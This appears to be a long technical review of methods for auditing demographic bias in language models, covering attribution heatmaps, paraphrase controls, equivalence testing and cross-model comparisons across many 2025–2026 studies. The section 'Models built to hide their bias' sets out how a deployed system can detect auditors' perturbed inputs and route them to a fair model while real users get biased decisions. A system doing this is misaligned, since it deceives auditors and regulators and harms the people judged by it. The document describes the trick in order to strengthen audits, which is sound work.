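A DBSA heatmap can help separate an identity effect from sensitivity to any rewording, because many of its near-neighbour replacements are close to one-word paraphrases. If the name scores no higher than words whose replacements barely changed the meaning, there is little reason to single it out. But a near neighbour can also change the meaning, and a heatmap of one prompt can't show whether the pattern holds for others. Deletion-based heatmaps are harder to use for this comparison because deleting a word usually removes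 information.

### Choosing the harmless edit

Matched paraphrases are only one option, and each control accounts for something different:

| Control | What the identity effect has to exceed |
| --- | --- |
| The same prompt again | Random variation between answers |
| A fixed irrelevant sentence | The effect of adding some text |
| A matched paraphrase | The effect of a rewording of similar size |
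| Another name from the same group | The effect of changing a name |
| A different irrelevant detail, such as a hobby | The effect of changing a fact about the person |

A paraphrase can change as many tokens as a gender swap without changing any facts about the patient, as when "fairly" replaces "somewhat." If a model reacts to every change in personal details, swapping "female" for "male" could affect its answer more than the paraphrase does, even though gender has no special importance. Changing the patient's hobby would be a useful second control.

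*Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026) compares name swaps in a search system with three other edits: an invented word in place of the name, a different adjective, and a different university. It warns that these other edits may not be neutral. Universities have social associations of their own, and replacing "Emily" with an invented word also removes a recognisable name.

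The control also has to fit the model. In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested 11 models on decisions in ten areas, including hiring and lending. They estimated a baseline flip rate of about 5% from 300 pairs of prompts that differed only in punctuation or one synonym. Swapping names and other demographic details flipped 2.2% of decisions on average, and no more than 4.7% in any area, so they concluded that demographic effects were within the noise.

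However, they applied the same 5% baseline to every model. Claude Opus 4.6 changed only 1.3% of its decisions across all the swaps in the study, including changes to credentials and framing. A 5% baseline could hide a real demographic effect in a model that stable.

Some identity effects remain under a suitable control. In *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) added "Black", "White" or the neutral word "standing" in the same position in multiple-choice questions about people, and measured the change in F1, an accuracy score with a maximum of 1. Averaged over five models, "standing" lowered F1 by 0.008, while "White" raised it by 0.025 and "Black" raised it by 0.102. The scores of two Qwen3 models hardly changed with any of the words, so the average changes come mainly from the other three. For GPT-5-mini, "Black" raised F1 by 0.201 and "standing" lowered it by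 0.036, a gap that is hard to attribute just to an extra word.

### Interpreting a null result

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5.2's paraphrases may change the meaning. In a medical description, even a small rewording can make a symptom sound more serious or a patient less reliable. The paraphrase then has a real effect, so the identity edit needs a larger one to stand out, and bias can be missed.

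An identity effect can also go undetected because the sample is small. For the smaller model on MedQA, the p-value of 0.27 implies a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. The data are therefore compatible both with no difference and with gender swaps flipping answers about 3 percentage points more often than paraphrases do.

In equivalence testing, the researcher chooses the smallest difference that would matter, then tests whether the data rule out anything larger. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, applied this method to 17 models, using the Q-Pain patients and six new cases. None of their 1,386 comparisons with White men was significant after correction. On the Q-Pain cases, they also ruled out a difference of more than 0.25 points on a 0-to-10 pain scale for 237 of 238 comparisons.

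The results for pain ratings and opioid decisions were both null, but only the pain result is good evidence that any difference is small. The opioid evidence was much weaker because differences of about 20 percentage points in the models' decisions remained possible in the first part of the study, which covered four models and the six new cases.

### Adding the control to an attribution study

An auditor can add matched edits to most of the methods described so far. For the interview request about the woman engineer, the procedure might be:

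1. Replace "woman" with "man" and count the tokens that change.
2. Write 19 harmless edits of the same size, such as "for a decade" instead of "for ten years", and have people check that the meaning stays the same.
3. Send the original and all 20 altered prompts to the same model through the same provider, and collect the same number of answers to each.
4. Calculate the same distance from the original for every edit, along with the signed change in the probability of "yes".
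5. Compare the identity swap with the harmless edits, then repeat the process on many applications.

If the gender swap were no different from the harmless edits, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of causing the largest change, so the lowest p-value one application can give is 0.05. Repeating the test on other applications shows whether the result is general. Including applications from men lets the auditor swap gender in both directions and use the signed regression.

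*EQUITRIAGE* shows why step 3 matters. Running the same prompt twice changed Gemini-3-Flash's answer in 0.4% of cases, while changing the name to another from the same group changed it in 18.5%. The gap suggests sensitivity to wording, but some of the changes may come from the provider and not the name, because Young and Matthews ran the name changes through a different provider from the main study.

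For models that return only text, the auditor can use counted answers or energy distance. Chance inflates these distances, but by similar amounts for the swap and the harmless edits if each has the same number of answers. With 100 answers to each of the 21 prompts, one application takes 2,100 queries.

A Shapley value analysis can also include the control. In a template like Captum's, one slot could switch between "woman" and "man", and another between "for ten years" and "for a decade". The second slot's score shows how much credit a harmless rewording gets under the same model and calculation. If it is as large as the first slot's score, the auditor has no good reason to attribute the first score to gender.

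## What scores on identity words reveal about bias

Once an auditor has ruled out general sensitivity to wording, a high score on "woman" or "Muslim" means that the identity affected the answer. Sometimes the identity should affect the answer, as in the gSMILE test where Dehghani and colleagues compared "What is the meaning of life?" with versions that asked for men's and women's perspectives.

For the neutral question, the heatmaps for all three models highlighted "meaning" and "life". In the gendered versions, GPT-3.5's heatmaps gave more weight to "women" than to "men", while Claude 3.5's treated the two words about equally. LLaMA 3.1's results varied, and sometimes one gender scored well above the other. All three models are now old. (The paper's numerical tests used Claude 2.1 instead of Claude 3.5.)

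Dehghani and colleagues describe these differences as fairness-related sensitivities and advise users to avoid gendered modifiers. But in these prompts the modifier is part of the request, so removing it would change the question. The paper also reports no significance test for the difference between "men" and "women". LLaMA's variable results are unsurprising because its scores varied the most between repeated runs of the neutral question.

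Even a reliable difference between the two scores would be hard to interpret, because they come from different prompts with different original answers. Suppose GPT-3.5's usual answer already resembles the one it gives from men's perspective. Removing "men's" would then change little, and removing "women's" would change more. This would suggest that the model treats the male viewpoint as the default. An analyst could check this more directly by sampling many answers to the men's, women's and neutral prompts and measuring which gendered set is closer to the neutral one. They could also read the answers for stereotypes.

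### When an identity word should matter

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, use a simple test of relevance: would removing the identity change the information needed to answer the question? If a high school student asks about the sign of the covenant for Jewish males, "high school student" is irrelevant but "Jewish males" is essential. Combining this test with a measure of influence gives four cases:

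| | The cue influences the answer | The cue has no influence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The question needs the cue | Expected, though the content may still be stereotyped | The model may have ignored part of the question |
| The question doesn't need the cue | Possible bias | No sign of bias |

An attribution score helps show whether an identity word affected the model's answer, but someone still has to judge whether it should have. GenderBias skipped that judgment by assuming that the gender word should always rank high.

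Zhang and colleagues had a language model judge relevance and rewrite the prompts accordingly. They checked 500 rewritten prompts by hand and agreed with 98.8% of them. In one error, the model removed "woman" from a question about what it means when a woman has short hair. In another, it kept "full-time worker" in a question about whether Americans have been working longer hours, probably because the topics are related. Most of these prompts attach an identity to an unrelated factual question, so relevance is usually obvious. Agreement might be lower for medical or legal advice.

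*When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026) examines a harder case, religious conversion. The simulated user had followed one religion all their life and felt drawn to another. The study tested 20 models, including GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on every ordered pair of 14 affiliations, which included atheism and agnosticism. GPT 5.4 rated each of the 3,640 answers from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging), and its ratings agreed well with those of six people on a sample of 28 answers.

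On average, the models were more supportive of people joining the Catholic, Bahá'í and Sikh faiths than of people leaving them. By this measure, they were least favorable to atheists, agnostics and Jehovah's Witnesses. Grok 4.20 showed the strongest asymmetries. Prompts describing a conversion and its reverse use almost the same words in a different order, so sensitivity to wording is unlikely to explain a pattern that holds across many pairs.

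Israelsen and colleagues decline to say whether these asymmetries are biases. Some religions don't accept new members, and religions differ in what they demand of members, so identical advice in both directions could be bad. An attribution score wouldn't settle the question, because any sensible answer depends heavily on both religions, and both words should therefore score highly whether or not the model favours one.

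### Finding biased predictions

Hate speech detection is a better setting for testing whether scores can find bias, because a model's verdict usually shouldn't depend on which group a comment attacks. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) used two collections of online comments, Civil Comments and Jigsaw, and looked at race (Black or White), gender (female or male) and religion (Christian, Muslim or Jewish). It left out comments with slurs, since a slur is legitimate evidence of toxicity.

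They compared two numbers for each comment. The first, sensitive token reliance, is the attribution score of the comment's identity word. If there are several identity words, it is the score furthest from zero. The second, individual unfairness, is how much the prediction changes when the group is swapped:

individual unfairness = | P(original, predicted class) − average of P(swapped, predicted class) |

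Individual unfairness compares a model's probability for a comment about one group with its average probability for the same comment about all the other groups. If a model gives "toxic" a probability of 0.80 for a comment about Black people and 0.74 for the same comment about White people, individual unfairness is 0.06. With three religions, opposite differences can cancel out. For example, if the probabilities are 0.60 for Muslims, 0.40 for Christians and 0.80 for Jews, the comment about Muslims has an individual unfairness of zero, because the other two probabilities average 0.60.

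The correlation between these two numbers is called the fairness correlation. A high value means that a method's scores identify the comments where swapping the group matters most. Wang and colleagues calculated it separately for each combination of group and predicted class, then averaged the absolute values.

The researchers tested 16 variants of attribution methods on two kinds of model. They trained two older classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, on the comments. They simply asked three small chat models, Llama3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, whether each comment was toxic. The table gives some results for race on Civil Comments. "Comprehensiveness" is the result of a deletion test that masks tokens, and higher is better.

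| Method | Fairness correlation, BERT | Comprehensiveness, BERT | Fairness correlation, Qwen3-4B | Comprehensiveness, Qwen3-4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Occlusion, absolute value | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 22.48 |
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 13.16 | 0.27 | 20.05 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 4.50 | 0.14 | 10.34 |
| Gradient, L2 | 0.50 | 4.82 | 0.32 | 12.30 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.06 | 0.77 | 0.06 | 11.41 |
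| Integrated Gradients, mean | 0.45 | 10.68 | 0.04 | 14.21 |
| DecompX | 0.40 | 16.08 | – | – |
| KernelSHAP | 0.21 | 5.99 | 0.02 | 11.49 |

Occlusion works like the deletion score from the hiring example, but masks each token instead of deleting it. The gradient methods produce hundreds of numbers per token, and the researchers combined these into one score in two ways. The mean keeps the signs, so positive and negative numbers can cancel out. The L2 norm squares the numbers first, so it measures only their overall size. Wang and colleagues think the mean does worse because it depends on getting the direction of each token's effect right. Individual unfairness has no sign, so direction also doesn't help much in predicting it.

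Of the 16 variants, an auditor without access to the model's weights could use only KernelSHAP and the two kinds of occlusion, and even these need the model's probabilities. KernelSHAP may have done poorly because its samples were small. On Qwen3-4B, it took a third as long per comment as occlusion, although estimating Shapley values well normally takes many more queries than blanking out each token once.

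The scores separated fair from unfair predictions well, even though the correlation was only 0.32. Wang and colleagues flagged the half of Qwen3-4B's 4,000 race predictions with the highest L2 gradient scores. Average individual unfairness was 5.02 points in that half and 0.09 in the rest, so the flagged half contained 98% of the total unfairness.

Asking a model to report its own bias worked much worse. Qwen3-4B flagged only 86 of the 4,000 predictions as influenced by stereotypes, and these were fairer on average than the others. GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model, flagged 399, which averaged 4.42 points, compared with 2.35 for the rest.

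In a study of 48 comments, annotators looked at attribution scores and rated how much each prediction seemed to rely on racial bias. Their ratings correlated with individual unfairness at 0.43 when they saw absolute occlusion scores and at 0.34 when they saw signed ones. With so few comments, this difference could easily be due to chance.

The method also doesn't need a complete list of identity words. For gender, using only pronouns such as "he" and "her" worked almost as well as using the full list of 222 words per gender.

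### What masking and swapping have in common

Occlusion has a built-in advantage in this comparison because both it and individual unfairness alter the identity word and measure the change from the same original probability. Some correlation between them is almost inevitable, so counting it as a success for occlusion is partly circular.

As in the hiring example, though, masking and swapping can give very different results. Suppose a model gives "toxic" a probability of 0.90 for the comment "Muslims are not welcome in this town". The probability might fall to 0.50 when "Muslims" is masked, because the comment no longer attacks a religious group, but only to 0.88 when the word is replaced with "Christians" or "Jews". Occlusion then gives "Muslims" a score of 0.40, although individual unfairness is only 0.02. The model is using the word to recognise an attack on a group, as a hate speech detector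 should.

Occlusion can also understate bias. If the model gives 0.45 for a harmless comment about a Muslim neighbour, 0.43 with the word masked and 0.15 for a Christian or Jewish neighbour, the occlusion score is 0.02 but individual unfairness is 0.30. An auditor who can run the extra queries should swap the identity words and measure the change directly.

The model's confidence could also explain some of the correlation. Suppose that swapping the group always lowers the log-odds of the predicted class by 0.5. If the model is 99% sure, the probability falls by only 0.6 points, but if it is 60% sure, it falls by 12 points. Attribution scores based on probabilities also tend to be larger for any word when a model is undecided. Wang and colleagues found that raw scores worked better than normalised ones, as we would expect if the scores partly detected overall sensitivity. Individual unfairness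 has no paraphrase control either.

### Faithfulness and reasoning

The methods that did best on comprehensiveness, the deletion test, were often not the best at finding bias. On BERT, DecompX had the highest comprehensiveness but a fairness correlation of only 0.40, while absolute occlusion had close to the lowest comprehensiveness and the highest fairness correlation. On Qwen3-4B, the mean version of Integrated Gradients had higher comprehensiveness than the L2 gradient (14.21 versus 12.30) but a lower fairness correlation (0.04 versus 0.32).

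Wang and colleagues give two reasons. First, the deletion test depends on the scores of all the tokens, while fairness correlation depends only on the identity words, so a method can rank most of a comment's words correctly and still give "Black" the wrong score. Second, the deletion test masks words, while individual unfairness is measured by replacing one group with another. A further reason applies to absolute occlusion. Because it takes absolute values, it gives high scores both to words that support the prediction and to words that oppose it, so the effects of removing them can cancel out.

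The study left out reasoning models because their predictions depended mainly on the intermediate reasoning and not directly on the input text. This limits how far the results apply to current leading models, which usually reason before answering. An auditor can still test such a model by swapping the group in the prompt and resampling the reasoning.

### Training a model on its attribution scores

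Developers who have access to a model's weights can also use attribution scores to reduce bias. Wang and colleagues added a penalty to the usual training objective:

loss = task error + α × average reliance on identity words

A larger α pushes the model harder to ignore identity words. For each fairness measure, the researchers picked the α that gave the best balance of accuracy and fairness on separate data. (They also tested whether scores could identify the fairest of several models, with worse results.)

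The most consistent improvement was in false negatives, which here are toxic comments that the model misses. With a penalty based on Integrated Gradients, BERT's gap in false negatives between comments about Black and White people fell from 8.85 to 2.14 percentage points, and accuracy fell from 79.0% to 78.0%. In the model chosen for individual unfairness, that measure fell from 3.64 to 2.98 points. But the gap in false positives rose from 1.04 to 3.34 points even in the model chosen to minimise it. (The table repeats some results exactly under different measures, so it may include copying errors.)

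A more common remedy, counterfactual data augmentation, adds copies of the training comments with the groups swapped. For race, it reduced BERT's individual unfairness from 3.17 to 0.50 points but widened the gap in false negatives from 10.0 to 18.5 points. Real comments about Black and White people differ in more than the name of the group, so a model can treat swapped copies of a comment almost identically and still miss more of the abuse aimed at one group.

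Combining the two approaches almost eliminated individual unfairness for race, reducing it to 0.001 points with one gradient-based penalty, but the paper doesn't give the accuracy of the combined models. A hate speech detector that learns to ignore group words altogether may have trouble telling an attack on a religious group from ordinary rudeness.

### Models built to hide their bias

Reducing the scores on identity words is a useful goal only if the bias falls too. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that the scores can be low even when a model makes its decisions entirely by race. They imagined a company that wants to use a biased classifier and has to let regulators test it as a black box. The company takes advantage of the fact that LIME and SHAP test models on strange, artificial inputs:

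1. Collect a sample of realistic inputs.
2. Alter them in the way that LIME or SHAP would.
3. Train a detector to tell the real inputs from the altered ones.
4. Send inputs that look real to the biased classifier, and send the rest to a harmless one.

Real people get biased decisions. The explanation depends almost entirely on altered inputs, so it describes the harmless classifier.

Slack and colleagues tried this on records of 6,172 criminal defendants, 1,994 communities and 1,000 loan applicants. The biased classifiers used only race or, for the loans, only gender. The harmless ones used made-up features unrelated to race or, for the loans, the size of the payments relative to income. The detector was a standard random forest with 100 decision trees. According to the paper, neither LIME nor SHAP flagged race or gender as an important feature in any test case.

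The company needs to control the system, have a sample of realistic data, and know roughly how the auditor will alter the inputs. It doesn't need to tamper with LIME or SHAP. Providers of language models already control their systems and have plenty of real prompts, and text with missing words is often easy to recognise. A provider could send "The applicant is a who has worked as an engineer" to a fair model and complete sentences to a biased one.

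An identity swap would be much harder to evade because it produces another normal input. If a classifier uses only race, changing the race in a realistic record should reverse its decision, as long as the detector accepts the record as real. A provider could still watch for many nearly identical requests, so auditors should spread out their tests and vary the applications.

Wang and colleagues examined a less deliberate form of concealment. Their training penalty lowers the scores on identity words, so it might hide bias without removing it. They repeated the bias-detection test on BERT models trained with this penalty to reduce racial bias. The fairness correlations changed little for occlusion and most of the L2 methods but dropped substantially for attention-based methods, especially when the penalty had also used attention.

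This is encouraging, but it doesn't make low scores reassuring. If training divided every identity score by ten, the fairness correlation would stay the same, so the scores could still show which predictions were the most biased. But an auditor who only checked whether "Black" was among the top five words might find nothing. The penalised models also weren't designed to detect altered inputs. Occlusion creates such inputs, so the trick that Slack and colleagues describe could still make its scores misleading.

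### Religious swaps in consequential decisions

*MIRAGE* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) tests for anti-Muslim bias in reasoning and decisions as well as in simple text completion. Each of its 1,200 base prompts has Muslim, Christian, Jewish, Hindu and secular versions. In some prompts the model writes a story or biography, and in others it moderates a post, assesses a loan, summarises a refugee's claim or scores a job applicant. The six models tested are GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, Mistral Large and three open models, so even the newest are more than a year old.

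The abstract reports large effects, but the limitations section describes the numerical results as placeholders, and the figures are labelled as illustrative pending replication. The paper therefore proposes a way to test the models but provides no evidence about how they behave.

The design's main measure for decisions can show a difference even when the model is unbiased. It is the average absolute difference between the Muslim version of a case and a matched version, based on five sampled answers to each. Because the cases are deliberately ambiguous, an unbiased model's answers to the same case may vary. Suppose it is equally likely to recommend "decline" (0) or "review" (0.5) for a loan, whatever the applicant's religion. If the researchers average the five answers to each version before comparing them, chance alone will produce an average difference of about 12 percentage points. A replication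 would need to add a baseline from repeated runs of the same version, as with any unsigned distance. Mohammad and Sheikh also plan to report signed differences.

Attribution could help explain any real difference. One loan application includes a credit score just below the threshold and an 18-month gap in employment. The table shows invented probabilities that a model recommends further review instead of rejection:

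| Name in the application | No employment gap | Employment gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suggests a Christian applicant | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Suggests a Muslim applicant | 0.60 | 0.40 |

For applications with a gap, the swap shows a disadvantage of 0.15 for the Muslim applicant. When scored separately in each version, the gap lowers the model's output by 0.05 for the Christian applicant and by 0.20 for the Muslim applicant. The same gap therefore counts more against an applicant who seems to be Muslim, which a score for the name alone wouldn't reveal.

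MIRAGE also adds news articles to 200 of the prompts to test whether recent coverage of conflicts increases bias. Scoring each article separately would show which had the largest effect.

### Removing irrelevant cues

Zhang and colleagues try to prevent irrelevant cues from influencing the answer. Their system finds statements about the user's identity, removes the ones that fail the relevance test, and answers the rewritten question. It can then adapt the answer's style to the user, checking that the content stays the same. They tested it on Llama3.3-70B, gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-8B with 18 identities covering education, religion, race, employment, age and gender.

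Their measure of bias is the average distance between the model's performance for each identity and its average performance across all 18:

personalization bias = average of | performance for identity i − overall average |

The paper reports an average reduction in bias of 66.3% across four tests. With the three models weighted equally, the average reductions were about 78% for factual accuracy, 68% for difficult general knowledge, 73% for ambiguous questions and 41% for refusing harmful requests. Instructing the models not to rely on the user's identity was less reliable and sometimes increased the bias.

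In an earlier version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues reported a 77% reduction, using a different safety test. Weighting the 12 results in each version equally gives an average of 69% for the earlier version and 65% for the later one. The change of safety test therefore explains only part of the fall, and the rest probably comes from how the researchers calculated the averages.

A large reduction in bias is also almost guaranteed, because once the system removes "I am Muslim" and "I am Hindu", the two users are asking nearly the same question. It matters more whether the answers remain good. On three of the tests, Llama's results were within 0.3 percentage points of those for prompts with no identity. On general knowledge, accuracy was 49.1% with the system and 50.1% with no identity in the prompt, a one-point loss that is larger than the original bias of 0.34 points.

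The original bias may also include some general sensitivity to wording. When Zhang and colleagues added a sentence about interning at a company, Llama's accuracy on factual questions changed by 0.8 points, while its average deviation across the 18 identities was 0.9. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but their similarity suggests that almost any irrelevant personal detail might have an effect. Running the same test with 18 neutral statements, such as ones about favourite foods, would show how much of the 0.9 is due to identity.

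The system's relevance test assesses whether an identity cue should affect the answer. Attribution scores on the original prompt could show whether it does, and therefore where the system is needed. They could also help find cues the system misses, since it looks only for explicit statements of identity. If it deletes "As a father" but leaves "my wife" later in the prompt, the model can still infer that the user is probably a man. Scoring the remaining words and then swapping "wife" for "husband" would show whether gender still affects the answer.

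## Comparing attribution scores across models

An attribution score depends not only on how much a word influences the answer, but also on how the model splits up the prompt, how long its answers are and how easily they change. Models differ in all of these, so an employer looking for the model that gender influences less can't rely on the scores alone. If "woman" scores 0.10 in one model and 0.05 in another for the same application, gender may not have less influence in the second.

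### Why equal scores can mean different things

A name may be one token in Model A and three in Model B, so scores for single tokens aren't comparable. Scoring the whole name avoids this problem.

Answer length is harder to deal with. Suppose changing "man" to "woman" lowers the log-probability of the original answer by 0.60 in both models. If the first model's answer has 3 tokens and the second's has 300, the average drop per token is 0.20 for the first and 0.002 for the second. Totals aren't comparable either, because a long answer's total can be the sum of many small changes that reflect only trivial differences in wording.

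In the hiring example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 changed the score for "woman" from −0.10 to −0.15. Some providers fix the temperature, so an auditor can't always match it across models. Even at the same temperature, one model may give its top answer a much higher probability than another model does, which affects its scores in the same way as a lower temperature.

The choice of scale can also decide which model looks worse:

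| Model | P(interview), man | P(interview), woman | Change in probability | Change in log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.10 | −0.41 |
| B | 0.97 | 0.92 | −0.05 | −1.03 |

Twice as many women lose an interview because of their gender with Model A as with Model B. But Model B rejects women nearly three times as often as men (8% against 3%), while Model A rejects them only 1.2 times as often. The difference and the ratio are both reasonable measures, so the auditor should choose one before seeing the results.

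Refusals can hide how differently a model treats men and women. Suppose Model A always answers and recommends 55% of men and 45% of women. Model B refuses 80% of requests and recommends 60% of men and 40% of women in the rest. If the auditor counts a refusal as no recommendation, the gap is 10 percentage points for Model A and only 4 for Model B, even though Model B's gap is 20 points when it answers.

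Models also differ in how much they react to any rewording. Yang and colleagues found that larger models were generally less sensitive to edits than smaller ones. Suppose a gender swap changes 15% of a small model's answers and 7% of a large model's, while matched paraphrases change 14% and 4%. The swap's excess over paraphrases is 1 percentage point for the small model and 3 for the large one, even though the swap changes about twice as many of the small model's answers.

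A local surrogate may also fit one model better than another, which makes its scores harder to compare. With 256 altered prompts, gSMILE's surrogate explained 43% of the variation for GPT-3.5 but only 24% for LLaMA 3.1, so equal coefficients would not describe the two models equally well.

### How normalising can reverse a comparison

Some methods rescale the scores within each prompt so that they add up to one. In this invented example, an analyst replaces parts of a job application with neutral words and records the size of the change in the probability of an interview:

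| Part replaced | Change, Model A | Share, Model A | Change, Model B | Share, Model B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "woman" | 0.05 | 50% | 0.12 | 15% |
| "engineer" | 0.03 | 30% | 0.40 | 50% |
| "for ten years" | 0.02 | 20% | 0.28 | 35% |

The word "woman" has more than twice as much effect in Model B as in Model A, but its normalised score is more than three times as high in Model A. This is because Model A hardly responds to anything in the application, so a small effect makes up a large share of the total. Ranking the words has the same problem, since "woman" comes first in Model A and last in Model B.

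The raw scores aren't enough to compare the models either. If rewordings that keep the prompt's meaning also change Model B's answer by 0.12, its score for "woman" may have nothing to do with gender.

### The claim that GPT-4o mini is less biased

Amara and colleagues concluded from ConceptX's results on GenderBias that GPT-4o mini is less biased than Gemma-3-4B and Mistral-7B. Their evidence is that the gender word tended to rank lower for GPT-4o mini. The word could rank lower simply because GPT-4o mini responds more strongly to words such as "CEO", just as Model B responds more strongly to "engineer". Comparing scores instead of ranks would not solve the problem, because ConceptX normalises its scores within each prompt.

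In the experiment, GPT-4o mini also wrote the neutral replacement words for all three models and the stereotyped texts that served as one of the targets. Its own answers may resemble those texts in style, though it is unclear whether this would raise or lower the rank of the gender word. The researchers took one answer per prompt and cut it off at 100 tokens, so a model that starts with general remarks might have been cut off before giving any gendered advice.

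ConceptX may also be more accurate for some models than for others. In the film review experiment, removing the top-scoring word changed Mistral-7B's sentiment rating by 0.247 with the version of ConceptX that deletes words and by 0.236 with TokenSHAP. For GPT-4o mini, ConceptX did worse than TokenSHAP, with a change of 0.291 compared with 0.348. Amara and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o mini relies more on words such as "not", which ConceptX doesn't score. ConceptX also did worse than TokenSHAP for Gemma-3-4B, so its weaker performance can't fully explain why the gender word ranked lower only for GPT-4o mini.

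These ranks are weak evidence that GPT-4o mini is less biased, though it may well be. A better test would directly compare each model's answers to the male and female versions of the prompt, with a harmless rewording as a control.

### DBSA's seven-model experiment

Rauba and colleagues used DBSA to score the words of a prompt for seven models, then compared the rankings for every pair of models. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two models rank the words in the same order and averages 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

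The correlations for the 21 pairs of models ranged from −0.07 to 0.44. The correlation between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 was 0.14, which is the median, yet the paper gives them as an example of models with higher alignment. GPT-3.5 had a much higher correlation with Mistral-7B, at 0.38.

The highest correlation was between Mistral-7B and MagicPrompt, a model that writes prompts for an image generator. MagicPrompt also correlated relatively well with Phi-3-mini (0.43) and Llama-3-8B (0.38). It is hard to see why MagicPrompt would process a legal or medical text the way these models do. The replacement words might explain the correlations. If GPT-4 suggested close synonyms for some words and poor ones for others, the words with poor synonyms would tend to score highly for every model.

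The paper doesn't say which prompt produced the correlations. The previous experiment used the clinical example, a description of a 45-year-old man with heart failure. If this one did too, each correlation is based on about 57 different words, numbers and punctuation marks. With that many items, unrelated rankings would have a correlation between −0.26 and 0.26 about 95% of the time. Seventeen of the 21 model pairs are in that range, including GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

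Low agreement could mean that the models rely on different words or that the scores are mostly noise. Running DBSA twice on the same model would help to distinguish these explanations, but the paper reports no such test. The usual correction for noise shows how much this matters:

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(rerun correlation for A × rerun correlation for B)

If two runs on the same model correlated at 0.90, the observed correlation of 0.14 between the two models would give an estimated true correlation of about 0.16. If the runs correlated at only 0.20, the estimate would be 0.70, and the two models would largely agree.

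The scores may be very noisy, since none of the five highest-scoring words in the clinical example had a statistically significant effect. Rauba and colleagues show that the correlation between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 fluctuates less as they sample more answers. But if they kept adding answers to the same sample, the correlation would stabilize anyway, because each new answer would have less influence on the total. They also got similar rankings with different distance measures, but if they calculated those rankings from the same answers, the same noise would affect all of them.

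Even a high correlation wouldn't show that two models treat identity cues alike. If they ranked 57 words in the same order, except that "male" came first for one and last for the other, the correlation would still be 0.90.

### Choosing the fairer model

Wang and colleagues tested directly whether attribution scores can identify the fairest of several hate speech detectors. They compared seven versions of each older classifier, such as BERT, which differed in how the researchers had trained them to reduce bias. They also compared four versions of each chat model, which differed only in their prompts.

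For each candidate, the researchers calculated the average absolute score of the identity words in a validation set, which had 500 comments for race, 500 for gender and 200 for religion. They then checked whether candidates with lower scores also had lower individual unfairness in a separate test set. The table shows the test results for Qwen3-4B on Civil Comments, in percentage points:

| Prompt | Race | Gender | Religion |
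| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain question | 2.55 | 2.41 | 3.32 |
| With examples | 3.18 | 3.34 | 3.76 |
| Imagine a world without bias | 2.98 | 3.16 | 2.20 |
| Don't rely on stereotypes | 2.02 | 1.83 | 1.71 |

The range was wider for BERT, whose individual unfairness for race ran from 0.50 to 4.43.

The two measures of success were the rank correlation between the validation scores and the test results, and the reciprocal rank of the fairest candidate. The reciprocal rank is 1 if the method puts that candidate first, 1/2 if second and 1/3 if third, and random guessing would average 0.52 with four candidates and 0.37 with seven.

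As a baseline, the researchers skipped attribution and measured individual unfairness on the validation set by swapping the groups. This baseline ranked the chat model versions perfectly, with a correlation of 1, and also had the best reciprocal ranks. No attribution method consistently matched it, although some did well in some cases, such as L2 gradient scores for race and religion in BERT.

The baseline has an advantage because it measures the same quantity as the final test. But an auditor could use it too, and it often takes less compute. For a comment about race, the baseline requires the model's probabilities for only two versions of the comment, while occlusion requires a separate run for every token.

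These results seem to conflict with the earlier finding that attribution scores detect biased predictions well. Wang and colleagues suggest that training or prompting a model to be less biased also changes how its attribution scores behave. Scores can then be comparable within each version of the model but not between versions.

For example, suppose every identity score is twice the prediction's individual unfairness in Model A and ten times the individual unfairness in Model B. Within each model, ranking predictions by score would perfectly identify the most biased ones. But if average unfairness is 4 points in Model A and 2 in Model B, the average scores are 8 and 20, and an auditor comparing them would wrongly conclude that Model B is more unfair.

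This test was also easier than comparing products from different companies, because all the candidates in each comparison were versions of one model, so they shared a tokenizer and gave the same kind of answer.

Neither attribution scores nor validation results predicted differences between groups in accuracy, false positives or false negatives better than chance.

### Comparing models by their answers

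An auditor can also compare models without calculating attribution scores. *Bias Similarity Measurement* (Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr, 2026) compared the answers that 30 models from the LLaMA, Gemma, GPT and Gemini families gave to over a million prompts. The newest model was GPT-5 mini, which is now more than a year old.

Most of the prompts came from two sets of questions, BBQ and UnQover. BBQ offers a stereotyped answer, an anti-stereotyped answer and "unknown", which is correct for its ambiguous questions. UnQover's questions are also ambiguous, but it offers only two answers and no "unknown".

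The bias score for BBQ is:

bias score = 2 × (stereotyped answers / answers other than "unknown") − 1

For ambiguous questions, the researchers multiply this by the share of questions the model got wrong. They then multiply all scores by 100, so 100 means completely stereotyped and −100 means completely anti-stereotyped.

Models get better scores under this formula when they answer "unknown" more often. Suppose one model answers "unknown" to 95% of ambiguous questions and gives the stereotyped answer to the rest. Its score is 5. Another model answers "unknown" half the time and gives the stereotyped answer in 60% of the remaining cases. Its score is 10, which is worse, even though it gives the stereotyped answer much less often when it doesn't answer "unknown".

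The results show why this matters. GPT-4o mini had an average score of only 0.47 on BBQ's ambiguous questions, which seems to support the conclusion from ConceptX. But on UnQover's gender questions, where it couldn't choose "unknown", its answers leaned towards women. (The average could also hide biases in opposite directions, since it covers several kinds of bias.)

Training models to follow instructions usually reduced the BBQ score. For LLaMA 3.1 8B, the score on ambiguous questions fell from 18.6 to 1.4, but for the smaller LLaMA 3.2 3B, it rose from 12.0 to 15.7. The training made the smaller model answer "unknown" more often, but mostly in place of anti-stereotyped answers, so a larger share of its remaining answers were stereotyped.

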